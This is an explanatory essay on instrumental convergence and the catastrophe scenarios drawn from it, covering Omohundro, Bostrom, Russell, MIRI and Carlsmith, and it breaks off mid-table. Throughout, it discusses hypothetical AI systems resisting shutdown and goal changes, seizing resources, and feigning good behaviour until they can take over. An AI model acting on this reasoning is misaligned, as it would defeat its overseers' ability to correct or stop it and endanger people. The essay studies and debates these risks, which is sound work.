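# Instrumental convergence and the kinds of AI catastrophe it predicts

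## What instrumental convergence says, and the two pictures of catastrophe drawn from it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to want many of the same means. An agent is anything that chooses its actions to achieve goals, such as a person, a company or some AI systems. Whatever its goals are, an agent can usually achieve them more fully if it continues to exist, if nobody changes them, and if it has more energy, money or computing power. People who study the risks of advanced AI use the thesis to predict how a very capable system might behave when they don't know its goals. Some conclude that such a system could endanger humanity even if its goal sounded harmless.

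The thesis depends on a distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent values a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. Someone who takes a second job to pay for a trip to Peru wants the trip more or less for its own sake, but would have no reason to keep the job if the trip were cancelled. A neighbour saving for a motorbike has a reason to take the same job. A stranger could guess that both of them want money without knowing what either wants it for.

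Writers on AI have drawn two pictures of catastrophe from instrumental convergence. In one, an extremely capable AI pursues a goal that has nothing to do with people and destroys them as a side effect. In the other, AI agents compete with humans for control of the world and win. Both start from an argument about the means an AI would use to reach its goals. That argument took shape in the late 2000s and used an imaginary chess robot as its example.

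### The basic AI drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show a common set of tendencies, so giving a system a harmless goal is not enough to make it harmless. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. In a ten-minute talk that March, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he made the case using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

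That goal leads almost immediately to self-protection. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so any action that leads to shutdown scores very badly by its own standard, and it will act to prevent being switched off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew could follow this reasoning and explain it to friends, while some adults at his lectures stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

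Goal preservation works in a similar way. In an example from *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), someone tries to make the robot value checkers as well as chess. The robot resists because it would then spend some of its time on checkers instead of chess.

Self-improvement has lasting benefits, since a more efficient algorithm or a faster way of learning improves every later game. It is also risky, because a change that subtly altered the robot's goals would last just as long. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything, and to write down their goals explicitly so that later versions would keep pursuing them. He thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement, because a capable system would look for a way around the ban, perhaps by building a second program to run the improved code.

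Space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) are resources that help with almost any goal, and a goal about chess gives the robot no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. In Omohundro's example, the robot breaks into other machines, copies itself and steals what it can use.

Omohundro used economics to explain why systems with very different designs would end up behaving alike. Economists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how much the agent values it. An expected-utility maximiser always picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. An even chance of something worth 10 or nothing has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers that gamble to a certain outcome worth 4. Agents that depart from this pattern can lose resources and get nothing in return. Omohundro's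 example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles without becoming better off. He argued that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would repair such flaws wherever the repair took few enough resources, and so behave more and more like an expected-utility maximiser.

The argument that enough optimisation must produce an expected-utility maximiser is open to doubt. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, observed that an agent that never expects to meet anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and saves itself the effort of removing them. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the expected-utility maximiser as a model of instrumental rationality but is sceptical of this argument. The model is still useful for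 working out which actions would serve a goal, but that doesn't show that a particular AI system resembles it.

The word "drive" has caused some confusion. Omohundro meant a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. Bostrom disliked the term because it suggests a psychological urge that willpower sometimes resists. Most people in modern societies have a reason to file a tax return, since failing to do so causes trouble that gets in the way of other things they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file one. Similarly, a chess robot doesn't need to fear death to guard its off-switch.

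### Bostrom's two theses

In his paper, Bostrom combined this argument about means with a separate claim about ends, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds every human in that skill, might care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

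One objection to the thesis is that such an intelligent mind would see that counting sand is pointless, or would discover what morality requires and act on it. Bostrom replied that even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to grasp them. He also drew support from David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate action without some desire, though the thesis doesn't require Hume to be right. The thesis does have limits, since a very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

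Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom noted that it does not mean engineers can easily give a system whatever goal they like. It also does not establish which goals are probable. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that one might expect a system trained for some task to want to perform that task, rather than want something picked at random from all conceivable desires.

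Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis says that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. That inference is contested. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, yet he is not at all likely to try to make it. Bostrom's list of these things includes Omohundro's four items, under slightly different names, and adds better technology.

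He attached exceptions to nearly every item. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, so keeping its goals intact could matter more to it than survival in the ordinary sense. An agent may also sometimes have reason to change its goals. If others can inspect them, it may gain by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal, because partners who can verify the change will offer it better deals. Omohundro, crediting Carl Shulman, had described an agent that adds a desire for retribution to its goals and lets its enemies see it, to deter them. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and one that arrives after competitors have claimed the available resources may find nothing left worth the effort of taking.

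The orthogonality thesis implies that a sufficiently intelligent AI would not necessarily be kind or wise. On its own it doesn't predict behaviour, since an AI that could want anything might do anything. The instrumental convergence thesis does predict behaviour, but on its own it is compatible with a world in which every superintelligence gathers resources to do good with them. Bostrom combined the two in the example of an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to remove threats to itself. It would cooperate with humans as long as that produced more decimals. If it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once, with no change in its goal, and its earlier good conduct would have given no warning.

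### The coffee robot and the Gandhi pill

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the survival argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," a line repeated in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which he co-wrote. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes a fuller version from a debate between Russell, Yann LeCun and other AI researchers. In it, a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person nearby will switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell claims that the robot will press the button, even without hatred, a desire for power or a built-in survival instinct.

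Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and every other outcome is worth 0, and let *p* be the probability that the person switches it off on the way. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected utility is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button, its expected utility is 1. Pressing the button therefore has the higher expected utility whenever *p* is greater than zero, even though survival is not part of the robot's goal.

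The result depends on the assumption that pressing the button has no downside and always works. Suppose pressing it instead reduces the robot's reward by *c*, because the coffee gets cold or because other people come running. Pressing is then worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *c*, so a robot that faces a small risk of shutdown and a large penalty for resisting does better to leave the person alone. *You can't get the coffee if you're dead* adds two conditions: the agent must be aware enough to connect its own shutdown with the missing coffee, and there must be no other measures to prevent the behaviour.

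One such measure is to leave the robot uncertain about its objective. *The Off-Switch Game* models a robot that treats a person's decision to press the off-switch as evidence about the true objective. Suppose the robot has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 3 or −2 to the person. Going ahead regardless has an expected value of 0.5, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot leaves the switch working, and the person knows which plans are bad and stops only those, the expected value is half of 3, or 1.5. So the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone, provided the person is not too irrational. The advantage disappears once the robot is certain of the plan's value, because it can then learn nothing from the person's decision. Within these limits, the design counteracts the drive toward self-protection, as Omohundro said designs can do for drives in general.

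The standard illustration of goal preservation is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked what he would do if someone offered it to him. Gandhi foresees that if he took the pill he would probably kill people, and he regards those deaths as bad, so he refuses. He might be content with his new desires after taking it, but he makes the decision with his current ones. *Preference stability* applies the same reasoning to AI, and adds that a less advanced agent might not know which changes to its own code would leave its goals intact, so it could fail to keep its goals even if it preferred to.

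*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) raises the opposite worry, that a highly intelligent system might escape its designers' control by swapping its goals for ones that are easier to achieve. Omohundro had discussed a similar problem, in which a chess robot keeps an internal count of the games it has won. If its utility function refers to the count, the robot can raise the number without playing, but tampering with the count achieves nothing if the function refers to games won in the world. The Gandhi argument therefore holds for agents that care about what happens in the world and judge a proposed change by their current goals, while agents built differently might accept a change to their goals.

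### Two ways it could end badly

More recent writers tend to group these means under "power", the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Tarsney observes that survival, resources and information all give an agent more power. Others use the word more narrowly, to mean either the number of options an agent has or its control over people.

The danger of a powerful AI lies in misalignment, which means that the AI aims at something other than what its designers or users want. Tarsney sets out two further claims needed to get from instrumental convergence to catastrophe. The first is that it is hard to be confident, before releasing a system, that training has removed its unwanted default tendencies. The second is that a superhuman AI that values power would be catastrophic for humanity, whether because humans would lose control of their future, because the AI's final goal would be ruinous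 once achieved, or because its best route to power would involve killing or enslaving people. Tarsney defends only part of this argument and is unsure how much weight to give the whole.

In one picture, the catastrophe comes from a ruinous final goal. The AI is an indifferent optimiser, which pursues its goal to the full and gives human welfare no weight. Yudkowsky and colleagues described this under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", and contrasted it with the science-fiction rebellion in which robots come to resent their low status. People need scarce resources to live, and an AI may have other uses for those resources. If it could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and could further its goal better by spending that energy on something other than human life, people would be unlikely to survive. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose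 sole final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In this picture, the AI usually has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition.

In the other picture, the AI is a rival agent, one that competes with humans for control or resources and must take their responses into account. People can switch it off, retrain it or build a replacement, so it has reason to stop them. The feared result is disempowerment, the lasting loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future. People might survive but depend on the AI's decisions, much as gorillas now depend on human decisions.

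| | Indifferent optimiser | Rival agents |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI agents | One, or one that has left the others far behind | Usually many, perhaps with different goals |
| Power gap with humans | Vast, so human resistance hardly matters | Smaller, at least at first, so human responses matter |
| What humans are to the AI | Material to use and an obstacle to clear away | Competitors for control and resources |
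| What the AI wants | As much as possible of some goal that leaves people out | Security, resources and freedom to act on goals that conflict with human ones |
| How fast events move | Usually fast, after AI begins to improve itself rapidly | Often slower, through competition, bargaining or open conflict |
| How it ends | Humans die as a side effect | Humans lose control for good and may or may not survive |

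A scenario can fit both columns. Bostrom included both dangers in a footnote about his pi-calculating AI: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Yudkowsky and colleagues expected that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, since humans could still destroy it before then. Such an AI would be a rival while it was weak and an indifferent optimiser once it was strong. Its final goal would be the same throughout, so much of the difference between the columns comes from how powerful the AI is relative to humans.

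The gap also affects how reliable convergence is as a forecast. Bostrom's boldest claims about resources concern an AI with no serious competitors, and he conceded that other powerful agents complicate its reasons in ways nobody yet fully understood. Tarsney likewise finds convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The argument about means is therefore stronger for the scenario in the left-hand column, although that scenario also requires an AI much further ahead of everyone else.

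Both pictures rely on instrumental convergence, but neither follows from it alone. Both also assume that AI systems have lasting goals of their own, keep unwanted goals through training, and seek power to a dangerous degree rather than merely standing to benefit from it. For extinction to occur as a side effect, the AI must also have a final goal that keeps benefiting from more resources, and must find it easier to take what people need than to work around them. The rival picture doesn't require as large a lead or as ambitious a goal. But it needs an explanation of why AI agents with different aims would oppose humans rather than one another, and why they would displace people they could have traded with.

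## The case that an indifferent optimiser would destroy humanity as a side effect

The idea that a machine could ruin the world while doing its job is older than the term "instrumental convergence". Marvin Minsky imagined an AI working on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares retell it in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), the machine might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search through proofs more efficiently.

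Minsky's machine would damage the Earth without any hostility, solely through its search for a proof. Its goal is modest, since a single proof would achieve it, but the search requires computing power. The machine could build more computers from the planet's matter and energy, and it has no set limit on how much to use.

In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without seizing anyone's computers. This is a weak test of Minsky's thought experiment, in which the machine has a lasting goal of its own, too little computing power to reach it and the ability to take more. There is no sign that the AI behind the proof was in that position.

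### What the paperclips were meant to show

A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has no natural stopping point, unlike one whose goal is to find a proof. Yudkowsky mentioned a paperclip-making machine in a March 2003 post to the Extropians mailing list, and Bostrom used the same example to make a different point in a paper he presented that summer.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first used paperclips to show that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives. He observed that people are rarely willing slaves, but a superintelligence could be content to serve humanity. It could equally want nothing but paperclips and resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he described how a well-meaning team of programmers might make a big mistake in designing the goal system, producing an AI that turns first the whole Earth and then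 growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He concluded that people should be careful what they wish for. He still favoured building a philanthropic superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because he thought it could help prevent other disasters, such as a war fought with advanced nanotechnology.

In Yudkowsky's version, humans give the AI some goal other than making paperclips. LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer*, a reference entry on an online forum about rationality and AI, reports his later explanation that the AI's internal processes then settle on a goal that looks completely arbitrary to the humans. The entry now uses the term "squiggle maximizer" for an AI whose goal is to make tiny molecular squiggles.

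Researchers use "outer alignment" for the problem of choosing the right goal and "inner alignment" for the problem of getting a chosen goal into the system. Bostrom's programmers could have avoided disaster by specifying a better goal, but that wouldn't help in Yudkowsky's version, because the AI never takes on the goal its makers specified.

### From an arbitrary goal to extinction

The argument that AI would cause human extinction begins with an AI whose goal gives no weight to people. The orthogonality thesis implies that such an AI is possible, and a failure of either outer or inner alignment could produce one.

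The AI's goal must also be one it can never fully satisfy. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines the machine's utility as the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The trillionth paperclip adds as much utility as the first, so the machine never comes close to having enough. A paperclip that lasts two years also adds twice as much utility as one that lasts one year, so the machine has a reason to protect its paperclips as well as make more.

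A goal with an obvious limit can lead to similar behaviour. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) gives the example of a machine whose task is to fill one cauldron with water, where a full cauldron scores 1 and anything less scores 0. When the water reaches the brim, the machine might be 99 percent sure that it has succeeded, since a sensor could be faulty or a leak could open. Extra water, extra sensors and a guard on the door might raise that to 99.9 percent. The goal doesn't penalise any of these things, so the machine uses whatever it can get. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to keep a single button pressed, and by the same reasoning that system would have a use for a great many resources.

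This extension to limited goals is easier to rebut than the paperclip case. If the designers penalise effort even slightly, the last fraction of a percent is no longer worth pursuing. Designers could also build an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold of success, an idea the economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1956. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that such an agent might still meet its threshold by building a second, more powerful agent that does maximise, but they still consider limited designs a promising line of research.

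An AI with unbounded goals does little harm if people can stop it, so the argument also relies on the AI having a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rivals. The step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, and the system could then quickly develop technologies that people can foresee but not yet build, including weapons able to disarm a nuclear power. It could then kill other agents, persuade them or block their attempts to interfere.

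To an AI in that position, people are both usable matter and a possible threat, as Bostrom observed of his pi-calculating AI. Perhaps the most serious threat they could pose is building a second superintelligence. In *Instrumental Convergence*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a competitor might destroy the AI or force it to share the universe's resources. The AI wouldn't control when people built that competitor, so a young AI might have to act before it was ready.

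These steps lead to extinction even if the optimiser has no malice towards humans. A builder who drains a pond has nothing against the frogs, but wouldn't spare them just because they had done nothing wrong.

### A tangle of strange goals

Yudkowsky and Soares make their current argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. The argument doesn't depend on an AI having a single simple goal. Like most people, they don't expect an AI company to produce a system whose only goal is to make paperclips. *The Problem*, published in February 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both of them work, makes a closely related case.

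Companies want AI that can carry out long, difficult projects, and MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Its example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which plays at full strength against every opponent and changes its plan as soon as something blocks it. An AI needs similar persistence to finish a large engineering project despite unexpected problems. But if its goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person who gets in the way is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall. MIRI concludes that developers can't remove the dangerous part of such a system, because the system needs the same machinery to work.

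That would be harmless in an AI with the right goals, but MIRI thinks developers have no way to supply them, because they grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. A training process adjusts a neural network until its behaviour scores well, and nobody chooses the motives that form inside. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which favoured humans who passed on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. The taste was a good guide to food until people invented sweets with little nutritional value. On this view, an AI will acquire goals that roughly match what its trainers rewarded, and those goals will diverge from the original aim as the AI becomes more capable.

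The result is an AI that cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things", as the If Anyone Builds It website puts it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that happy, free, living humans would not be the best means to any of them. The AI would prefer a fast plan because it leaves less time for something to go wrong. Several superintelligences might agree to share resources, but each would still have a reason to stop humans from creating another superintelligence that would claim a share.

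Having many goals also makes it more likely that the AI will never be satisfied. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, quotes the book's claim that in a large mixture of preferences "at least one is likely to be open-ended", which makes the mixture impossible to satisfy fully. Suppose each preference has a 1 percent chance of being open-ended, independently of the others. An AI with a hundred preferences has a 63 percent chance of having at least one that is open-ended, and an AI with a thousand is almost certain to. Carlsmith replies that an AI with alien motives might not have many of them, and might, for instance, care only about some odd version of the reward it received in training.

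MIRI doubts that testing would reveal the danger in time, because an AI has reason to behave well until it is strong enough to take over. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction at more than 90 percent if governments don't intervene aggressively in the near term. MIRI recommends delaying superintelligence for a long time, possibly for generations, whereas Bostrom in 2003 wanted it developed as soon as possible.

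*The Problem* also argues more briefly that "most possible goals" would be very bad for humans, so not knowing an AI's goals is no reason to treat good and bad outcomes as equally likely. Gallow's answer, given in the previous section, is that training doesn't pick a goal at random from everything conceivable. The case therefore depends mostly on the comparison with natural selection, which Carlsmith thinks is flawed in an important respect. Natural selection could not have made early humans care about genetic fitness directly, because they had no such concept. AI systems learn from human writing what honesty and helpfulness are before developers begin to shape their conduct, so training can build on those concepts. He adds that a system can know what honesty is without caring about it.

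### A world divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to find out exactly when an agent would leave people alone, and built a mathematical model to do it. Their world consists of separate regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region and decides which of its resources to use there. Actions can consume resources or yield new ones, and the agent's resources determine what it can do next. At the end the agent gives each region a score that depends on the region's final state, and adds up the scores:

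*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

The world is divided into regions, one of which has people living in it, and the agent always finds a strategy with the highest possible total score across the regions. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there, and it acts in such a region only to get resources for use elsewhere.

Some ways of getting resources return more than they use. Solar panels, for example, eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action a "cheap lunch" if it preserves the resources it uses and also yields new ones.

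Suppose the agent is indifferent to the human region, and let *u* be the highest score it can reach in the other regions without taking resources from the human region. Suppose also that it could extract resources from the human region that would make possible a strategy elsewhere scoring more than *u*. By the main theorem, every optimal strategy then takes resources from the human region. The proof is that an indifferent agent gives the human region the same score, *k*, whatever its condition, so a plan that leaves the region alone can total at most *u* + *k*. A plan that takes the resources can score more than *u* elsewhere and still get *k* from the human region, so its total is higher.

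An agent that cares a little about the human region may still take resources from it. Suppose that taking them would raise the agent's score elsewhere by more than the difference between its scores for the region's best and worst states. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

The paper includes a toy world, the "Bit Universe", that is small enough to work through by hand. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and leaves a permanent X. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It values 1s, though perhaps more in some regions than in others.

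In a simple example, an agent can act on two regions with four cells each. The factory region starts as 0000, and each 1 there is worth one point to the agent. The human region starts as 1011, the arrangement its inhabitants prefer, but the agent is indifferent to it. If the agent leaves the human region alone, the best it can do is burn two factory cells and use the energy to turn the other two into 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns all four human cells instead, it can turn all four factory cells into 1s and score 4.

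| Value to the agent of a 1 in the human region | Best score if it leaves the human region alone | Best score overall | Human region at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | XXXX |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 4 | XXXX |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 1111 |

In the middle row, the agent places some value on the human region. It still burns the region, because doing so raises the factory score by 2, while the region's best and worst states differ by only 0.8. In the last row, the agent cares more about the human region than about the factory, and it spends energy to turn the remaining 0 into a 1, even though the inhabitants wanted the 0. An agent that cares a great deal about the region can therefore still remake it against the inhabitants' wishes if its preferences differ from theirs.

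In this example, the agent meets no resistance when it burns the human cells. If people could defend their region well enough that burning each cell took a full unit of energy, the agent would gain nothing by attacking and the theorem wouldn't apply. The model therefore supports the prediction of extinction only when an AI can take resources with little effort, as it could with a decisive strategic advantage. Whether a less dominant AI would do better to trade depends on how many resources each action uses up, which the theorem takes as given.

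An AI that can take energy from both the Earth and space has no reason to choose between them, even though space contains far more. It would ignore the Earth, as some writers have suggested it would, only if stripping the planet used more resources than it yielded. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that implausible. A square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and plants and other living things hold about another 100 million joules per square metre on average.

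Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the mathematics isn't difficult. It describes an idealised agent that is more or less omniscient. The agent stands outside the world it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's destruction or improvement only crudely. The agent judges its plans entirely by the final state of the world, so lying or killing along the way doesn't affect a plan's score.

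### Motives that rule out actions

Human morality is partly about actions themselves, not just their long-term results. A person who refuses to lie doesn't usually calculate whether one lie now would prevent five later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he published his essay in November 2025, thinks the safety of advanced AI could rest on motives of this kind.

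Carlsmith concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky and Soares. He finds it plausible that current training methods produce alien motives. He accepts for the sake of argument that if a superintelligence optimised the world very hard for slightly wrong values, the result would be roughly worthless to humans. He even thinks that the standard argument for takeover applies to an AI with perfect long-term values, since it too could do more good with more power. But he argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to seize power, not one whose long-term values they would be happy to see it pursue without limit.

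Whether an AI attempts a takeover depends, in his account, on four things:

- its ambition, or how much it wants what power would bring
- its inhibition, or how averse it is to the actions involved
- its fear of the consequences of failure
- how satisfied it would be if it behaved itself

An open-ended preference gives an AI some ambition. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that any ambition is enough to make an AI take over, which would be true if taking over involved almost no effort or risk. If it is risky, or requires actions that the AI strongly dislikes, other considerations could outweigh an open-ended preference. There also seems to be no strong commercial reason to build AI with unlimited ambition. Customers may want a system that works towards a result for several years, but that requires far less ambition than optimising all future galaxies.

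The AI's inhibitions don't have to match human ones exactly. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", an alien concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a situation where it has a real chance to seize power, and the difference leads it to do so. He compares this with software that recognises cats in photographs, which makes mistakes on specially altered pictures that would never fool a person but is still reliable enough for most new photographs. A slightly wrong concept of a cat would probably do much more harm if the task were to produce the most catlike image possible, and Carlsmith thinks long-term goals resemble that task.

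The main difficulty for this proposal, which Carlsmith himself discusses, is that an AI with a strong long-term goal and a rule against lying has a reason to look for a way to take over without lying. The more routes to takeover it has, the more likely it is that one of them breaks no rule it cares about, even if its rules are exactly those of a good person. Stronger rules create other problems. An AI with an absolute prohibition on lying might become obsessed with the tiny chance that any given sentence was false, and be of little use for anything else.

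Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike anything in its training, simply because it was more intelligent and had more options. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to prevent this. They could increase an AI's abilities only while it had no dangerous options, then train and test it again at its new level before giving it important work. Other AI systems could help them check work that humans can't easily judge.

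Carlsmith's objection is strongest for AI of intermediate ability, which people can still partly contain. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence with thousands of easy routes to power, and Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in such a system. He hopes that safer, weaker systems will help researchers find a better method before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares have argued that small errors in an AI's long-term values would be disastrous, but Carlsmith has not seen a comparable argument that small errors in its rules about actions would lead it to seize power.

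### The stadium builder

Another critique, the LessWrong post *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution*, objects to how MIRI argues from useful AI to dangerous AI. It illustrates the supposed error with a person who is about to meet a stranger and wonders how many children the stranger has. The person reasons that the number is a non-negative 32-bit integer (a whole number that fits in a certain amount of computer memory), and that more than 99.9 percent of those integers are greater than a million, so the stranger probably has more than a million children.

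Each statement about the integers is true. The mistake is to replace a specific description, "a number of children", with a vaguer one that also covers billions of irrelevant cases. The critic calls this diagnostic dilution, and finds it in the following chain of reasoning, which the post admits is a caricature of MIRI's:

1. An AI builds football stadiums without human help.
2. It must therefore show many kinds of goal-directed behaviour.
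3. Goal-directed agents often seek to eliminate anyone who threatens their goals.
4. The AI is therefore likely to seek to eliminate threats.

To build a stadium, the AI has to cope with unreliable suppliers, negotiate with planners and decide where to spend money, but it doesn't have to eliminate anyone. The conclusion seems to follow only because the third statement is about goal-directed agents in general and no longer about building a stadium.

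The critic allows that extra premises could repair the argument. An AI that had to build stadiums while under attack might well need to eliminate threats, and a military AI could too. A system that learns some goal-directed habits might also pick up the rest as it becomes more intelligent. The critic doubts this second possibility because developers could get an AI to build stadiums without the additional habits. They might combine many narrower systems, each with a record on smaller projects, or train one system in a detailed simulation of a city. Either way, what the AI learned for the job would be enough to explain its success.

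One reader objected that stadiums are too easy an example. People already know how to build them and can check the result, but nobody could simulate the elimination of all disease in enough detail to train an AI on it. Another reader changed the task from building a stadium to running one for the highest possible income. That job never ends, and an AI that could get away with it might earn the most by taking control of the world economy and directing its money to the stadium. The critic answered that this reader had given the AI a goal, whereas the post assumes only that it performs a task. MIRI has to explain how an AI that performs long tasks comes to have a boundless goal.

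One commenter replied with a calculation. Let *Y* be the class of goal-directed agents, *X* the smaller class of agents that do long and useful projects, and *A* the outcome in which an agent tries to eliminate threats. If every member of *X* belongs to *Y*, then

P(*X* | *Y*) ≤ P(not *A* | *Y*) / P(not *A* | *X*)

Suppose that 99 percent of goal-directed agents are dangerous in this way, but only 10 percent of those that do useful projects are. The other 1 percent of goal-directed agents must then include 90 percent of the useful ones, so useful agents can make up at most about 1.1 percent of all goal-directed agents (0.01 divided by 0.9). The commenter thought it strange to treat useful agents as so rare, since an agent that completes long projects is the standard example of one that pursues goals.

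The critic readily accepted that useful agents are rare. Instrumental convergence is a claim about a vast range of conceivable agents, and any particular set of useful behaviours makes up a tiny part of that range. The inequality is correct, but we can't use it to judge how dangerous useful AI would be without first deciding which agents to count. If *Y* contains every agent that could exist, useful ones may be as rare as the critic supposes. If it contains only the agents that companies are likely to build, useful ones may be common, but then we can't simply assume that 99 percent of the class is dangerous.

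MIRI does argue that training gives unpredictable goals to the agents that companies are likely to build. The critic set this argument aside, saying that the difficulty of instilling the right goals doesn't matter until someone has shown that a useful AI with slightly wrong goals would be dangerous. That seems too quick, because if training does leave AI systems with open-ended goals that their developers never intended, MIRI can apply instrumental convergence to those systems directly, without reasoning from goal-directed agents in general.

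## The case that AI agents would displace humans as rivals

The extinction argument assumes an AI so far ahead of everyone else that human resistance hardly matters. Many people who worry about AI doubt that any one system will ever have such a lead. They expect companies and governments to run large numbers of capable systems at once, and they think humans could still lose control to them.

AI agents could displace humans through a takeover, in which they try to gain control and people fail to stop them. They could also displace humans through competition, if AI systems do nearly every job better than people and humans gradually lose influence without any system planning it. These possibilities rest on different assumptions, so a proof that no AI would ever try to seize power would rule out a takeover but barely reduce the danger from competition.

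### Gorillas and the second species

Stuart Russell made the best-known comparison, between humans and gorillas, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and the future of gorillas now depends on what humans allow. Russell asked whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are, and called this the gorilla problem.

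The AI researcher Richard Ngo turned a similar thought into an argument in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He suggested that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, and that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals. If those goals conflict with human ones, he argued, the AIs will end up in control of humanity's future. Ngo called this the "second species" argument, because humans would become the second most powerful species on Earth.

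In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) finds this kind of comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled the fate of mice. A human who had learned nothing from other people might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so culture and technology may explain much of the apparent advantage of intelligence. Most importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can choose how to train AI systems and what to let them do.

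We can also infer little about motive from the comparison. People have harmed gorillas mainly by clearing forests and hunting, and hardly anyone has wanted to rule over them. Ngo described three ways an AI might gain power: it could want power as a means to something else, it could want power for its own sake, or people could hand it power. Instrumental convergence is only about the first.

### Carlsmith's six premises

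Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to estimate how likely an AI takeover was. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, and that understand the world well enough to see how power over people would affect those plans. These systems also outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or political strategy.

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and he gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. He doesn't assume that an AI system maximises a utility function, that it improves itself at explosive speed or that a single system comes to dominate the world. His *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) compares his probabilities with those of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events.

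| By 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
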